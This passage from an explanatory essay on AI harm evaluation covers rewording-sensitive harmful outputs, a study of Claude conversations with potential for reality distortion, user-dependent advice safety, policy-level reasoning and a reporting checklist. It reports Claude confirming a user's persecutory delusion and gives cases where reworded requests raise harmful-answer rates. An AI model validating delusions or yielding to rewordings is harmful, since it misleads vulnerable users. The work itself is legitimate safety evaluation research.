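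Small changes in wording can matter even more. Another model, Phi-4, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users will encounter, so an evaluator needs a realistic sample of requests as well as many answers to each.

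The method is also limited because it requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack. It uses another language model to classify answers as harmful, and those classifications can be wrong. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and only models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Potential harm and realised harm

An evaluator can search real conversations instead of writing test questions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was potential for reality distortion, which it found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. An example is Claude confirming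 a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him.

At 100 million conversations a day, this rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. But it measures the potential rather than actual effects of Claude's answers on users. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the research that it cannot directly confirm harm from snapshots of conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of realised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of realised action distortion in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

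About a tenth of the cases with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion showed signs of realised distortion. The researchers looked for realised distortion in both groups, and moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. It would therefore be wrong to divide the rate of realised distortion (0.048%) by the rate of severe potential (0.076%) and conclude that 63% of severe cases led to harm.

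The severe rate is also sensitive to classification errors. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Because moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, misclassifying even a few per cent of them as severe would noticeably raise the severe rate.

The study has no comparison group either. Without the model, a man who believes that his colleagues are spying on him might have found similar encouragement on an internet forum, or a friend might have talked him out of the belief. Anthropic suggests randomised trials as future work, which could help to show how much difference the model made.

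Two of the findings should influence how evaluators design tests. Most of the reality distortion patterns grew worse as the conversation went on, but 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed tested only single exchanges. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average, so an evaluator who used these ratings to measure benefits could count some of the harm as a benefit.

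### The same answer for different users

An answer that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a few. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge rated each answer on a seven-point safety scale, first for a generic user and then for a user with a specific background. For users with several disadvantages, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few disadvantages, the average stayed the same or rose slightly.

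Users might solve this problem themselves by mentioning their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five personal facts to each question, which raised the rating for the most vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4. The facts users said they would disclose were nearly the same as those professionals considered most important, so choosing one set over the other made little difference.

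The researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. A two-point drop on a rating scale also can't be converted into a number of injuries.

Treating every user as typical could greatly distort an estimate of harm. Suppose that 6,000 of the 60,000 falsely reassured users have a condition that makes delay dangerous, and that bad advice adds 5.5 percentage points to their risk of serious illness but only 0.5 points to the risk of the other 54,000. The advice would cause 330 added illnesses in the first group and 270 in the second, for a total of 600. An evaluator who applied the 0.5-point increase to everyone would predict 300, half the true number.

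### Judging a reply as a policy

A chatbot gives similar answers to everyone who sends a similar message. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. It says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

One of its examples is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A few of the 1,000 users might want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find. Anthropic concludes that Claude can probably say which chemicals to keep apart. But it wants Claude to refuse some requests even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others, because the harm would be severe.

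Anthropic lists factors close to those an evaluator needs, including the probability of harm, its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and what difference Claude's answer makes. Claude must also weigh the benefits of answering, and should not assume that an unhelpful answer is safe. Anthropic also counts harm to its own reputation and finances, which an independent evaluator should leave out.

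The same exercise works for medical advice. Suppose 1,000 people describe the same symptom and 20 of them have the early stage of a serious disease. These are three possible policies:

| Reply | Doctor's appointments | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| The symptom is harmless | 0 | 0 |
| See a doctor now | 1,000 | 20 |
| Ask about two warning signs, then refer those who have them | 100 | 18 |

The first reply is correct for 980 of the 1,000 people, so a grader who sees one healthy user's conversation might pass it, even though giving it to everyone would miss every case. Choosing between the other two replies means deciding whether finding two more cases is worth 900 more appointments.

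This kind of document doesn't show how Claude behaves in practice. Claude also cannot see who else is sending the same message, so it has to guess what the 1,000 users are like. An evaluator with access to real conversations can replace that guess with data.

### A reporting checklist

Yu and colleagues provide a detailed checklist for designing benchmarks. Among other things, they ask designers to state which risks the benchmark leaves out, justify its severity scales and record the exact model version. They reserve the word "probability" for estimates that account for real use, and recommend "observed rate" for raw test results. The checklist has no item for a comparator or for benefits.

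The shorter list below covers what a reader needs to judge how much harm an AI system adds. Before release, an evaluator will have to estimate many of these figures, and should give a range for each estimate and say which ones are guesses. If even a rough estimate is impossible, the evaluator should publish the failure rate without describing it as a measure of harm.

| Item | What to report for the invented chatbot | Reason |
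|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Results against no AI, last year's model and websites | The same chatbot adds 600 illnesses or prevents 400, depending on the alternative. |
| Absolute risk difference | 6 more cases per 100,000 users than with no AI | A relative risk of 1.3 could describe a handful of extra cases or a great many. |
| Number exposed | Ten million users, of whom two million asked about the symptom | A small risk can cause many illnesses if enough people run it. |
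| Severity | How many of the illnesses are fatal, lasting or curable | A pass-fail rate gives a fatal error and a trivial one equal weight. |
| Benefits | Illnesses that good advice prevented, counted separately from those that bad advice caused | Counting only failures favours a chatbot that refuses to answer, while a net total can hide the people it harmed. |
| Spread across groups | Added cases among users who asked about the symptom, and among those with conditions that make delay dangerous | An average can hide a high risk to a few people, and the breakdown helps the maker find the answers to fix. |
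| Uncertainty | A range for each estimate, including an upper bound of 3/n where n tests found no failures | Readers cannot otherwise distinguish a safe model from a small test. |
| Assumptions about individual cases | A 23% probability that the chatbot caused a given user's illness if it hastened and prevented none, and possibly much more if it did either | A court or company might otherwise treat the excess share of cases as the probability for one claimant. |
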